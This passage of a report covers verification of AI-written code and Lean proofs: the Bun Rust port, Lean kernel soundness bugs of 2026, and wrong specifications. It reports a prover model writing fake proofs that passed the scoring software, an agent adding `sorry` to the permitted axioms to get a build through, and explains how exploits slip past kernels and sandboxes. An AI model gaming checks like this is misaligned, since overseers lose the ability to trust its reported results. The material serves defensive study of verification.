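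Another error resembles the one in binary search. An agent had used 64 as a placeholder for the size of a storage block that should have held 2,048 entries, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests didn't reach this limit, but real projects did. The smaller limit also exposed an older mistake, where the program used a position just outside an array. Rust stopped the program when this happened, but the Zig version for macOS and Linux had no such check and would have written to the wrong place in memory.

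Memory safety was the main reason for the port, and the compiler didn't fully establish that either. Sumner reports that about 4% of the Rust code was inside `unsafe` blocks, many of them needed to call C and C++ libraries. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system produced a week after the merge, counted 13,365 such blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. Counting lines understates the risk, because a mistake in an `unsafe` block can affect safe code elsewhere. Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* describes a reported case in which a function that any safe code could call returned a reference to text whose memory the program had already freed. The compiler should have prevented this, but an `unsafe` block inside the function hid the connection between the text and its memory.

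Such functions came first on the audit's list of repairs. Bun's developers now also run part of their code in Miri, a tool that looks for forbidden operations while a program runs. According to Rust's documentation, Miri can expose errors in a particular run but cannot show that code is free of them.

The two reviewing agents caught some errors in code that compiled. In one case, Bun called a library to close a connection and then immediately freed the connection's memory, which the library still needed and would later free again. A reviewer that saw only the changed code and was instructed to assume it was wrong found the bug before the merge. Such a reviewer is a learned verifier, so its failure to find a bug doesn't prove the code is correct.

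Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of new code that no person had fully reviewed. He is right that the suite couldn't show the port was correct. But the port was only meant to behave as the old version did, and the compiler checked for some errors that the tests had missed. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs still present in the last Zig release. That number can't be compared directly with the 19 new errors, because some of the fixes came from work after the translation and nobody knows how many new errors remain. After the merge, the team began running automated tests with random inputs on Bun's parsers, which led to around 15 further fixes.

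The old Zig version of Bun could have served as the specification for the Rust version, as source code does in translation validation, so checking more than this didn't require a separate, complete specification. A validator for Zig and Rust would have had to show that each translated function behaves like the original, and the call that vanished with its assertion would have failed that check. Building such a validator for two full programming languages would be a large project. It would also have required the translation to preserve every bug in the Zig code that didn't violate Rust's rules.

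## Errors in the checkers themselves

Compilers and test suites let many errors through by design. A proof checker is supposed to let none through, but it is also a program and can have bugs. A *soundness bug* in a proof assistant's kernel makes it accept a proof of a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large mathematical collaboration that checked its results in Lean, calls such bugs rare but not unknown.

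One soundness bug can be enough to prove anything. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of "0 = 1" will also accept a proof of any other statement, true or false.

### How search finds rare bugs

Rare bugs in proof checkers did little harm when people wrote all the proofs, since an honest mathematician has no reason to look for them. Suppose a kernel wrongly accepts one in every 100 million faulty proofs. Someone who submits 1,000 faulty proofs has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting at least one accepted, while a training run that submits 100 million has a 63% chance.

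Once a faulty proof has earned a reward, training makes similar proofs more common, as it does with answers that fool a learned verifier. The pressure to exploit bugs is strongest when a statement is false or a problem is too hard for the model, because a bug is then the only way to earn the reward. AlphaProof's training partly avoids this by also rewarding disproofs. A person who earns money from accepted proofs can search for bugs deliberately, because the kernel's source code is public.

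*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model that learned to cheat while being trained to write Lean proofs. The scoring software let each submission include its own commands and helper definitions, and the model used them to write fake proofs that passed. The developers wrote a stricter program to inspect the structure of each submission and resumed training from the 80th step. The cheating largely stopped, and on 1,024 training problems the retrained model produced a higher share of valid proofs than the cheating one.

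*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found at least three invalid proofs among those credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They passed because of a bug in Lean's front end, which processes source files before the kernel checks anything. The paper recommends using the strictest available checks during training as well as in the final evaluation.

### Proofs with unproved assumptions

A model can get a worthless proof accepted without exploiting a bug in the checker. Lean lets a file declare axioms, and the kernel accepts whatever follows from them. Lean also treats the placeholder `sorry` as an axiom. Models have passed verification by using unproved assumptions of this kind.

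Lean's editor shows a blue tick next to a theorem once the kernel accepts its proof, even if that proof uses an unproved lemma from another file. The Lean Language Reference therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Ordinary proofs use at most Lean's three standard axioms, so an auditor can reject any proof that depends on another. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a server that scores proofs in bulk and reports whether each one compiled and whether it used `sorry`. Those two results don't reveal an axiom with a different name.

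The producer must not control the list of permitted axioms. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents formalized a result about quantum computation. At every build, the project's software listed the axioms its main theorems relied on and stopped if any was not on the permitted list. On 20 May 2026, it stopped because a helper lemma had no proof yet. An agent assigned to fix this instead added `sorry` to the permitted axioms. An audit caught the change fourteen minutes later, and the project restored the list and proved the lemma. This is the only such change in the project's records.

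Some extra axioms show that a proof requires additional trust, not necessarily that it cheats. For example, each use of Lean's `native_decide` command adds an axiom stating that the compiled code gave the right result. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, exploits this. One of Lean's text functions had a logical definition and a compiled version that disagreed on an extreme input. The company's engineers found the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, then used it to derive a contradiction and "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel worked correctly. Lean showed its blue ticks, but the axiom listing revealed the extra assumption.

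The listing depends in turn on Lean's records. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, explains that code in a proof file can add a theorem to those records without sending it to the kernel. The service's own proof check assumes that nobody has done this. The tool lean4checker catches it by running the stored proofs through the kernel from a clean start.

### The Lean kernel bugs of 2026

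Checking a proof again doesn't help if the kernel is wrong. Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4's developers then added features to the kernel, mostly for speed, and these introduced some bugs.

A Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, which run while Lean processes the file. Mathematicians use them to define notation and automate proofs. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious metaprogram could exploit the bug to get any theorem accepted. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug gave attackers no new capability, because the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where attackers already had cruder ways to cheat.

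Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Kumar's disproof contained no placeholders, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

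The developer's postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel's bug concerned nested inductive types. An inductive type defines a kind of object by listing the ways to build one. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. The type is nested if its objects can contain structures such as lists of objects of the same type, as a tree contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler one, and in some cases the conversion dropped a part that the kernel had not fully checked. nanoda did check that part, but the disproof contained an expression there that the old nanoda wrongly accepted because of its own bug.

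On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released the new version the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, which had been fixed about a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that models strong enough to find the bug had now become available.

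These repairs led to a wider review of the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists twelve kernel changes, including the two from July. Five fix soundness problems and a sixth fixes a possible one. Most of the others add checks. Two of the five problems, including the Collatz bug, could also defeat Lean's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs if that procedure used only the official kernel.

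More bugs followed within two weeks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes three ways to derive a contradiction, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. The first came from how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons, which let the order of comparisons change their results. The second came from a faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition. The third came from the runtime, the supporting code that runs Lean programs, where a counter could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory. The same release stopped using an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because its bugs could also cause wrong results. A small kernel therefore doesn't guarantee a small trusted computing base, because the kernel depends on the code underneath it.

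According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), Selsam's three bugs need a deliberately constructed input and don't affect people who only check their own work. The bugs therefore give little reason to doubt mathematics that people had already formalized. Anyone who has kept such a proof can also recheck it with a repaired kernel. People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

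### Checking an untrusted proof

Lean's recommended procedure for untrusted proofs uses a tool called comparator:

1. The person who wants the proof writes the theorem's statement in a separate file.
2. Comparator processes the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the submission's code can reach, and exports the result as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, comparator confirms that the exported theorem matches the separate statement and sends the proof through one or more kernels.

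Lean's usual stored files can contain code that runs when Lean loads them, but an exported proof contains only definitions, statements and proofs. The export step therefore protects users against the bug Hulin found, because no metaprogram can run next to the kernel that accepts or rejects the proof. It did not protect them against the Collatz bug, which the proof data itself triggered. The comparison in the third step catches submissions that redefine the notation so that the theorem appears to mean something else.

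According to the Lean Language Reference, users still have to trust Lean's logic, comparator's code, the sandbox, the separate statement, and the absence of a bug that affects every kernel used. Sandboxes can fail, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay by the formal-methods specialists Max and Thomas, mentions the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as one of several recent breaches. Users can also easily leave out the second kernel, nanoda, which Lean's *Comparator* describes as optional.

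### What a second kernel adds

Suppose each of two kernels accepts a given false proof with probability one in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both accept it with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

If two kernels each accept a false proof once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both accept it once in a million cases. If one kernel is a copy of the other, both accept it once in 1,000. Most real pairs are somewhere in between. If half of each kernel's errors come from a shared component, both accept the false proof about once in 2,000 cases, 500 times as often as independent kernels would. Even if only 1% of the errors are shared, both accept it about once in 91,000 cases, or 11 times as often.

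The 2026 bugs give some idea of how independent Lean's kernels are. The table compares nanoda with lean4lean, a kernel that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself.

| Bug in the official kernel or runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Nested types (Collatz) | Didn't have this bug, but an old version accepted the disproof because of another | Had the same bug |
| Remembered comparisons | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
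| Test for propositions | Accepted the false proof | Probably unaffected |
| Counter overflow | Unaffected | Not reported, but it uses the same runtime |

lean4lean had the Collatz bug because Carneiro had ported the official kernel's treatment of inductive types. nanoda has a different author and uses a different language, but it still failed on the test for propositions. Programmers who work separately can make the same mistake, especially if they follow the same design. Four bugs are too few to estimate a probability, but they make the figure of one in a million look optimistic.

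That figure also holds only if false proofs arrive at random. An attacker who can run both kernels can look for a weakness in each one separately. If each kernel accepts one false proof in a thousand, this takes about 1,000 attempts per kernel, or 2,000 in total instead of a million, if a single proof can use both weaknesses. The Collatz disproof combined two weaknesses in this way.

A second kernel is still worth running. An attacker then has to find two weaknesses, unless the kernels share one, and nanoda would have stopped the exploits of two of the three August bugs. skybrian also quotes the postmortem's advice to keep both kernels up to date. The version of nanoda that was current when Kumar published his disproof would have rejected it.

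### Testing and verifying kernels

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public collection of tests for Lean kernels. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* reports the results for an experimental variant of nanoda that skips some comparisons to save time. The variant rejected all 49 invalid tests and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones, including all of Mathlib, which it checked in about six minutes. The two valid files it rejected have unusually numbered entries, and these failures affect only completeness.

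Several of the invalid tests are based on old bugs. nanoda once accepted two of them, and Anthony Wang found another with the AI prover Aristotle. New kernels can therefore avoid known mistakes, but passing 49 tests doesn't prove that a kernel is sound. Carneiro explains that soundness bugs usually occur where there are few tests because the developer never thought of the error. He recommends independent kernels and formal verification as well as tests.

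lean4lean serves both of these purposes. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Because Carneiro wrote it in Lean, people can also use Lean to prove that it follows the rules of Lean's logic. That work is incomplete. Carneiro had to downgrade some of the properties it needs from theorems to conjectures after an error came to light in his own earlier proof. A 2025 revision of *Lean4Lean* reports a correctness proof for parts of the kernel, but *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* lists inductive types, where the Collatz bug occurred, among the last areas still to be formalized.

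Even a complete proof would show only that the program follows the stated rules, not that the rules are free of contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Carneiro had earlier proved Lean 3's logic consistent using strong assumptions about set theory, but that proof doesn't directly cover the additions in Lean 4.

Candle, which Kumar co-authored, is further along. It is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light that has been proved correct down to machine code. HOL Light has a simpler logic than Lean, and its kernel has no special rules for inductive types. Other code constructs them from more basic definitions, and the kernel checks every step. Users still have to trust HOL4, which checked Candle's correctness proof, as well as the formal description of the processor and the processor itself. Candle also can't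 check Lean proofs directly, so it doesn't solve the problem for the many projects that depend on Mathlib.

Breitner's lean-inductive-models applies part of this approach to Lean by translating inductive types into simpler forms that a kernel can check. It caught both known exploits of the remembered comparisons.

### A bet on the next false proof

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a false proof will fool experts for long. Max wins if, within a year of their essay, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result, the proof passes comparator, and experienced Lean users need at least 48 hours to find that it is flawed. Kumar's disproof would not have counted, because anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat.

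Both men expect more soundness bugs to turn up and some model to exploit one. Max thinks that companies will keep training models on Lean because it gives clear rewards, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. He says it is unclear whether OpenAI's researchers set out to find all the bugs they reported, or whether a model came across some of them while being trained to earn rewards.

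Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, thinks such tricks are fragile. For example, Lean rejects the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof before it reaches the kernel if the definition is written as ordinary source code. Investigators can also load an exported proof safely and inspect it in many other ways, and a trick that fools the kernel is unlikely to get past all of these checks.

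Thomas's argument is most convincing for short proofs. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits, and Thomas worries about exploits hidden in very large submissions. Automated inspections can search that much code, but only for signs that somebody has thought of. Thomas also concedes that he has paid little attention to errors in the trusted statement, which can make a proof misleading even if every kernel is correct.

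## When the checked statement is not the intended one

Even a bug-free kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Whoever wrote the statement may have required too little, assumed something impossible, or never considered the situation in which the program later fails.

### Weak, vacuous and silent specifications

A *weak* specification leaves out part of what its author wanted. Suppose the contract for a sorting function requires the right order but not the same elements:

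for all positions i < j: out[i] ≤ out[j]

A function that returns the empty list for every input meets this contract, because an empty list has no elements in the wrong order. A program verifier will accept the function, although it discards the user's data.

A *vacuous* specification has assumptions that contradict each other, for example:

if n < 3 and n > 5, then n = n + 1

No number meets both conditions, so no case can make the statement false, and a kernel correctly accepts a proof of it. Contradictions are harder to spot in real problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a problem from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems in Lean, in which N had to be the smallest period of a sequence. The Lean version required that no number below N be a period. That apparently included 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 places always leaves it unchanged. No sequence could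 meet the condition, so the theorem had a trivial proof.

A *silent* specification captures everything its author had in mind, but the trouble comes from something else. A compression library should satisfy

decompress(compress(d)) = d for all data d

This formula does not cover files that `compress` never produced, and an attacker is free to send one of those.

Lean's conventions for arithmetic make it easier to write a wrong statement without noticing. Every operation in Lean has to return a value, so 2 / 0 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. The formula n − m + m = n therefore fails for natural numbers when n = 0 and m = 1, because the left-hand side is 1.

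### How often translations are wrong

AlphaProof's translator got about 60% of its test problems right in a single attempt. Later measurements have typically been similar, at least for difficult material. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 227 graduate-level statements into Lean. Lean compiled 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% were faithful to the original, so about a third of those that compiled were wrong.

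A system can prove a formal statement that mistranslates the original problem. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 statements that a system had both written and proved. About 74% were true and not trivial, but by the paper's estimate only about 43% expressed the original problem. For a problem whose answer was 129, one statement was merely that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. The 43% estimate is rough because it rests on one person's reading of 45 examples, only six of which represented the type of statement that made up a third of the proofs.

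*M2F* (2026), which presents a system for formalizing textbooks, reports a more favourable result. Its developers compared every theorem they used as a proof target with the book and found nothing to correct. But they kept no record of individual judgements and don't give the number of statements they audited. Textbooks may also be easier to translate than competition problems, since they usually state a theorem and its conditions in full.

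When one model writes both the statement and the proof, it could choose a statement that is easy to prove. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, and the study found no evidence of systematic gaming when a model wrote the statement and proof together. The two models' errors may therefore be mostly misreadings. That could change if developers rewarded a model for every accepted proof of a statement it wrote itself.

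Errors in benchmarks distort theorem provers' scores in both directions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,300 problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with mechanical proof that something was wrong. These numbers are not error rates, because many problems appear in several versions and half of the 398 are axioms in a single benchmark. The researchers also corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of error can therefore have a plausible overall score because the errors offset each other.

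### The ProofGate audit

Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, combine four checks on published Lean proofs:

1. List the axioms each proof depends on, according to the kernel.
2. Search the proof for forbidden tactics.
3. Look for a counterexample by trying to prove the statement's negation.
4. Score how closely the formal statement matches the problem in ordinary language.

They applied the checks to the proofs that three provers had published for miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had published 438 proofs and Kimina-Prover-72B had published 197. None contained a placeholder, and none used axioms other than Lean's standard ones and those needed to trust its compiler. When the audit also disallowed the compiler axioms, all the DeepSeek proofs still passed, but 11 of Kimina's failed because they used `native_decide`, which relies on the compiler.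 However, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* lists an invalid miniF2F proof credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so the two audits may have covered different files.

The matching score, however, marked 15.2% of the statements behind DeepSeek's proofs on the test half of miniF2F as misaligned with their problems. The provers didn't write these statements, so any mismatch comes from the benchmark. A language model computed the score by comparing texts, and no person checked the individual results. The rate is within 1.2 percentage points of one that experts had found, but the two methods may have flagged different statements.

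The third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, had no miniF2F proofs to audit, because its "released proofs" were the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Goedel-Prover-V2 may well have proved them, but outsiders can't confirm that from the release.

### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 Aristotle, the Lean prover from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124, which had been open for almost 30 years. The problem concerns sets of bases d for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For each base, the allowed numbers are those whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of one allowed number from each base. With bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 20 is 12 + 1 + 7, where 12 is 110 in base 3, 1 is 1 in base 4, and 7 is 10 in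 base 7.

A harder version excludes the smallest powers of each base. Its mildest form excludes only 1, so every allowed number must end in 0 when written in its base. This version needs an extra condition, that no number greater than 1 divides all the bases. If all the bases were multiples of 3, for example, every allowed number would be too, and so would every sum.

Aristotle had proved the easier version. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, replied that Erdős had asked the easier question in two little-known collections from 1997. The harder one came from a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and Aristotle's proof did not appear to help with it. Bloom said the solved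 version was about as difficult as a competition problem and doubted that many people had seriously tried it.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* calls the statement a misformalization, weaker than what Erdős intended. Bloom puts less blame on the people who wrote the Lean version, because their statement matched a question in print. He speculates that Erdős himself may have miswritten the problem in 1997. If so, even a perfect translation of the 1997 text would have missed the intended question. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in the public collection of formal conjectures, now lists the two versions as separate theorems and credits Boris Alexeev, using Aristotle, with proving the easier one.

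Provers also expose such errors, because a misstated problem is often suspiciously easy to prove or refute. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* mentions a missing condition in problem 56 and a typo in problem 480, where the Lean statement required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. On a small benchmark, one such error can change a score a lot. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, or about two, of the 68 open problems that Bloom chose for *FrontierMath Erdős*. If one of those two statements had been easier than intended, the model's real score would have been half as high.

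### lean-zip

zlib is a widely used compression library written in C. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI model converted it to Lean, and the result, lean-zip, passed the library's test suite. The model then proved properties of the new code. chihchengliang (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, credits the project to Kim Morrison, a developer of Lean, with Claude Code contributing in about 660 sessions. Lean's chief architect described the achievement in a talk, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

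One of the main theorems is, in outline:

if data has fewer than 1,073,741,824 bytes, then decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The theorem that decompressing compressed data returns the original holds for every compression level. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, so on its own it doesn't establish that the compressed output is smaller than the input or that other programs can read it. The project's other proofs and its test suite have to cover those requirements.

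In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes trying to break lean-zip by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the work wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. He also removed an optional link to the original C library. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib, and used several tools that detect forbidden memory operations. In almost 106 million runs, it found four inputs that crashed the program, which revealed two flaws.

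One was in the archive parser, which reads the header of a ZIP file and extracts the contents. Nobody had written a theorem about this parser. The header gives the size of the compressed data, and the parser requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore made the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary `unzip` tool checks for this.

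The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If the header gives the largest possible size, 2⁶⁴ − 1, this sum is too large to store, like the sum in the faulty binary search, and it wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and copies file contents past the end of that space. An attacker can sometimes use such a buffer overflow to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was pending when kirancodes wrote.

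The result can be read as a success for verification. The tools found no memory errors in the Lean code itself, which kirancodes calls the remarkable part of the experiment. Both flaws lay outside what the proofs covered, so neither contradicts the theorem, and a better proof of it would not have prevented them.

But people run the whole program, so anyone who used lean-zip to open a stranger's file was exposed to both flaws, however sound the proofs were. De Moura's "every possible input" refers to data that a user wants to compress, whereas an attacker chooses what the program decompresses. The theorem covers decompression only for files that lean-zip itself produced, so it can't explain why the code also withstood millions of damaged files. The agent credited much of that resilience to Lean's type system, which prevents many memory errors even in code without proofs.

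The specification did not require the parser to reject claimed sizes larger than the file. Adding that requirement would have made both flaws unreachable through a ZIP header, but the runtime bug would have remained for other Lean programs.

### What each remedy can detect

Several methods test a specification before anyone relies on it. They differ in which errors they can find.

| Method | Weak specification | Vacuous specification | Silent specification |
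|---|---|---|---|
| Proving test consequences | Detects it if a test covers the missing requirement | Detects it if a test confirms that a right answer is allowed | Only if someone thinks of the case |
| Searching for counterexamples | Rarely, because weak statements are usually true | Often | No |
| Comparing independent formalizations | If the versions differ | If the versions differ | Only if one version covers more |
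| Translating back into ordinary language | If the reader notices what is missing | If the reader notices the contradiction | No |
| Human review | Depends on the reviewer and on the number of definitions | Same | Only if the reviewer looks beyond the original requirement |

*Test consequences* work like unit tests for a specification. For the input ⟨1, 5, 2⟩, someone writing a sorting contract can try to prove that it allows the output ⟨1, 2, 5⟩ and rules out ⟨1, 2, 2⟩. Both tests are needed because a contract that requires just sorted order fails only the second, and a contradictory contract, which rules out every output, fails only the first.

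A slow but obvious program can replace a list of tests. De Moura wrote three lines that apply a function to every element of a tree, then asked an AI model for a version that wouldn't use more and more memory for nested calls. The model wrote about 70 lines of code and proof, including a theorem that both versions always return the same result. A specification like this determines every output, so it can't be weak in the way the sorting contract was. It doesn't cover running time or memory use unless someone adds requirements for them.

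*Counterexample search* is reliable when it flags a statement, but it misses most unfaithful statements. Che and colleagues' tool, ProofPatch, tries random values, tests whether the assumptions contradict each other, and drops each assumption in turn to see whether the theorem needs it. On 1,527 statements that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, it found counterexamples or contradictions in 47, of which 45 were labelled unfaithful. The other two are false for n = 0, so their labels may be wrong. When unnecessary assumptions were counted as well, the tool flagged 85 statements, of which 75 were labelled unfaithful. But it found only 5% to 8% of all the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent, but were about something other than the intended problem.

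A language model that compared each statement with the original text found 87% of the unfaithful ones. It was much less precise on graduate-level material, where only 40 of the 78 statements it flagged were unfaithful. Giving it ProofPatch's evidence didn't improve its accuracy, because it had already flagged most of the same statements.

If two people or models independently translate the same sentence into formal statements P and Q, a prover can compare the translations by trying to derive each from the other. But if P and Q are both theorems, each implies the other even when they are about different things. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" implies Fermat's Last Theorem, since a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can ignore the assumption. *SemantEq* (2026) addresses this by inspecting the finished proof. The assumption must contribute to every part of the proof, including each branch of a proof by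 cases, and only certain kinds of step may be used to get from one statement to the other.

Disagreement between versions shows that at least one is wrong, but agreement does not prove that they are right. Two models may both produce versions that fail to account for subtraction stopping at 0, just as two kernels can share a bug. *M2F* notes that a reviewing model can likewise share the failures of the model that wrote the statement. Amazon nevertheless relies on redundant translation to formalize written policies.

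*Translating back* means asking a model that hasn't seen the original text to describe the Lean statement, then comparing its description with the original. A reader who doesn't know Lean can then notice that half of the problem is missing. But a description such as "n minus m plus m equals n" omits the convention that makes the formula false. If the statement resembles a famous theorem, the model may also describe that theorem instead.

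The closest measurements are of models that read both texts directly. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were much better at detecting missing requirements and wrong definitions than subtler translation errors. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors in a set of 92 difficult problems, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. At that precision, a model is useful mainly for deciding what a person should read first, though newer models probably do better.

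### Reviewing statements and the definitions beneath them

A person who relies on the kernel can read only the statement and skip the proof, which usually saves a lot of work, but the statement has to include everything the proof assumes. A list of axioms doesn't show an assumption written into the theorem as a condition. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* openly turned an unproved classical result into such a condition and left it to reviewers to judge. *KAPPA* (2026), which describes agents that check proofs in statistics papers, has a script that lists which of a theorem's conditions its proof uses. Reviewers can then separate the results a theorem depends on from leftovers of an earlier version.

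Even a formal statement written in good faith may be hard to compare with the intended one. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), another discussion among Lean users, Timothy Chow argues that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches a lemma in a paper. He considers famous conjectures more manageable because many people can agree on one formal statement of, for example, the Riemann hypothesis and use it to judge every claimed proof.

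The effort depends on how many definitions lie beneath the statement. Che and colleagues use a small example:

- `clamp lo hi x` is the larger of lo and the smaller of hi and x, which keeps x between lo and hi.
- `score x` is `clamp 0 100 x`.
- The theorem states that `score x` is never negative.

The theorem doesn't mention `clamp`, but a reviewer who skips that definition doesn't know what the theorem means. In general, the reviewer has to read every definition the statement uses, every definition those use, and so on down to a library the reviewer already trusts.

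If there are D such definitions of similar length, the amount of reading grows in proportion to D, and the risk of a mistake grows too. Suppose each definition has a 1% chance, independent of the others, of containing an error that the reviewer overlooks. The chance that none does is 0.99^D, which is about 90% for 10 definitions and 37% for 100. To be as sure about 100 definitions as about 10, the reviewer would have to miss errors about a tenth as often.

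Definitions also change after the review. If someone rewrites `clamp` as `min(hi, max(lo, x))`, the new version agrees with the old one whenever lo is at most hi, but for lo = 5, hi = 0 and x = 7 the old one gives 5 and the new one gives 0. All the proofs in the example still compile and the text of the theorems is unchanged, so nothing alerts the reviewer that some of the theorems now mean something different.

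ProofPatch therefore stores a fingerprint of each reviewed statement and of all the project's definitions it depends on, in the fully expanded form that the kernel checks. If a fingerprint changes and the kernel can't quickly confirm that the old and new versions are equivalent, the statement goes back to the reviewer. Che and colleagues tested this on 229 real changes to Mathlib, with 12,898 invented review decisions, of which ProofPatch sent back 118. A tool that compared only the text of the statements would have missed 78 of these, while one that sent back every theorem in a changed file would have returned all 12,898. In one case, changing one line above a definition affected 26 theorems whose own text stayed the same.

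Sharing definitions reduces the work, since a reviewer reads each one only once for all the theorems that use it. Definitions in Mathlib are also better tested, because many people have already proved things with them and a wrong definition tends to make expected results unprovable. But open problems often need concepts that Mathlib lacks. In December 2025 the public collection of formal conjectures had more than 4,000 lines of supporting Lean files intended for Mathlib. Joseph Myers, one of the judges of AlphaProof's olympiad solutions, noted in the same discussion that some of those definitions would need more proved facts about them before anyone could be confident they were correct. Google DeepMind was paying at least one contributor to prove such facts, starting with random graphs and planar graphs.

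## Which safety-relevant outputs can be put into checkable form

People and models write proofs and programs in formal languages, so a checker can read them directly. But AI systems also issue refunds, change databases, give medical advice and write political messages, and some of these outputs can do more damage than a wrong proof. A sound checker can give assurance about such an output only if five conditions hold:

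1. The output has a formal syntax, so a program can read it without guessing what it means.
2. The property is about the output itself, not about its later effects or anybody's motives.
3. Someone can state the property formally, and other people can review the statement.
4. The check is affordable, because there is a short certificate or a *decision procedure*, a method that always ends with the correct yes or no.
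5. Nothing takes effect before it has passed the check.

The answers depend on the property as well as the output, so each row of the table gives one example.

| Output | Example property | Formal syntax | About the output itself | Possible to state and review | Affordable | Possible to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code patch | It never reads outside an array | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes, before release |
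| Access policy | Only administrators can delete records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, before installation |
| Network configuration | Internet traffic can't reach the patient database | Yes | Yes, given a correct map of the network | Yes | Usually | Yes, before installation |
| Database query | It reads only the table of orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
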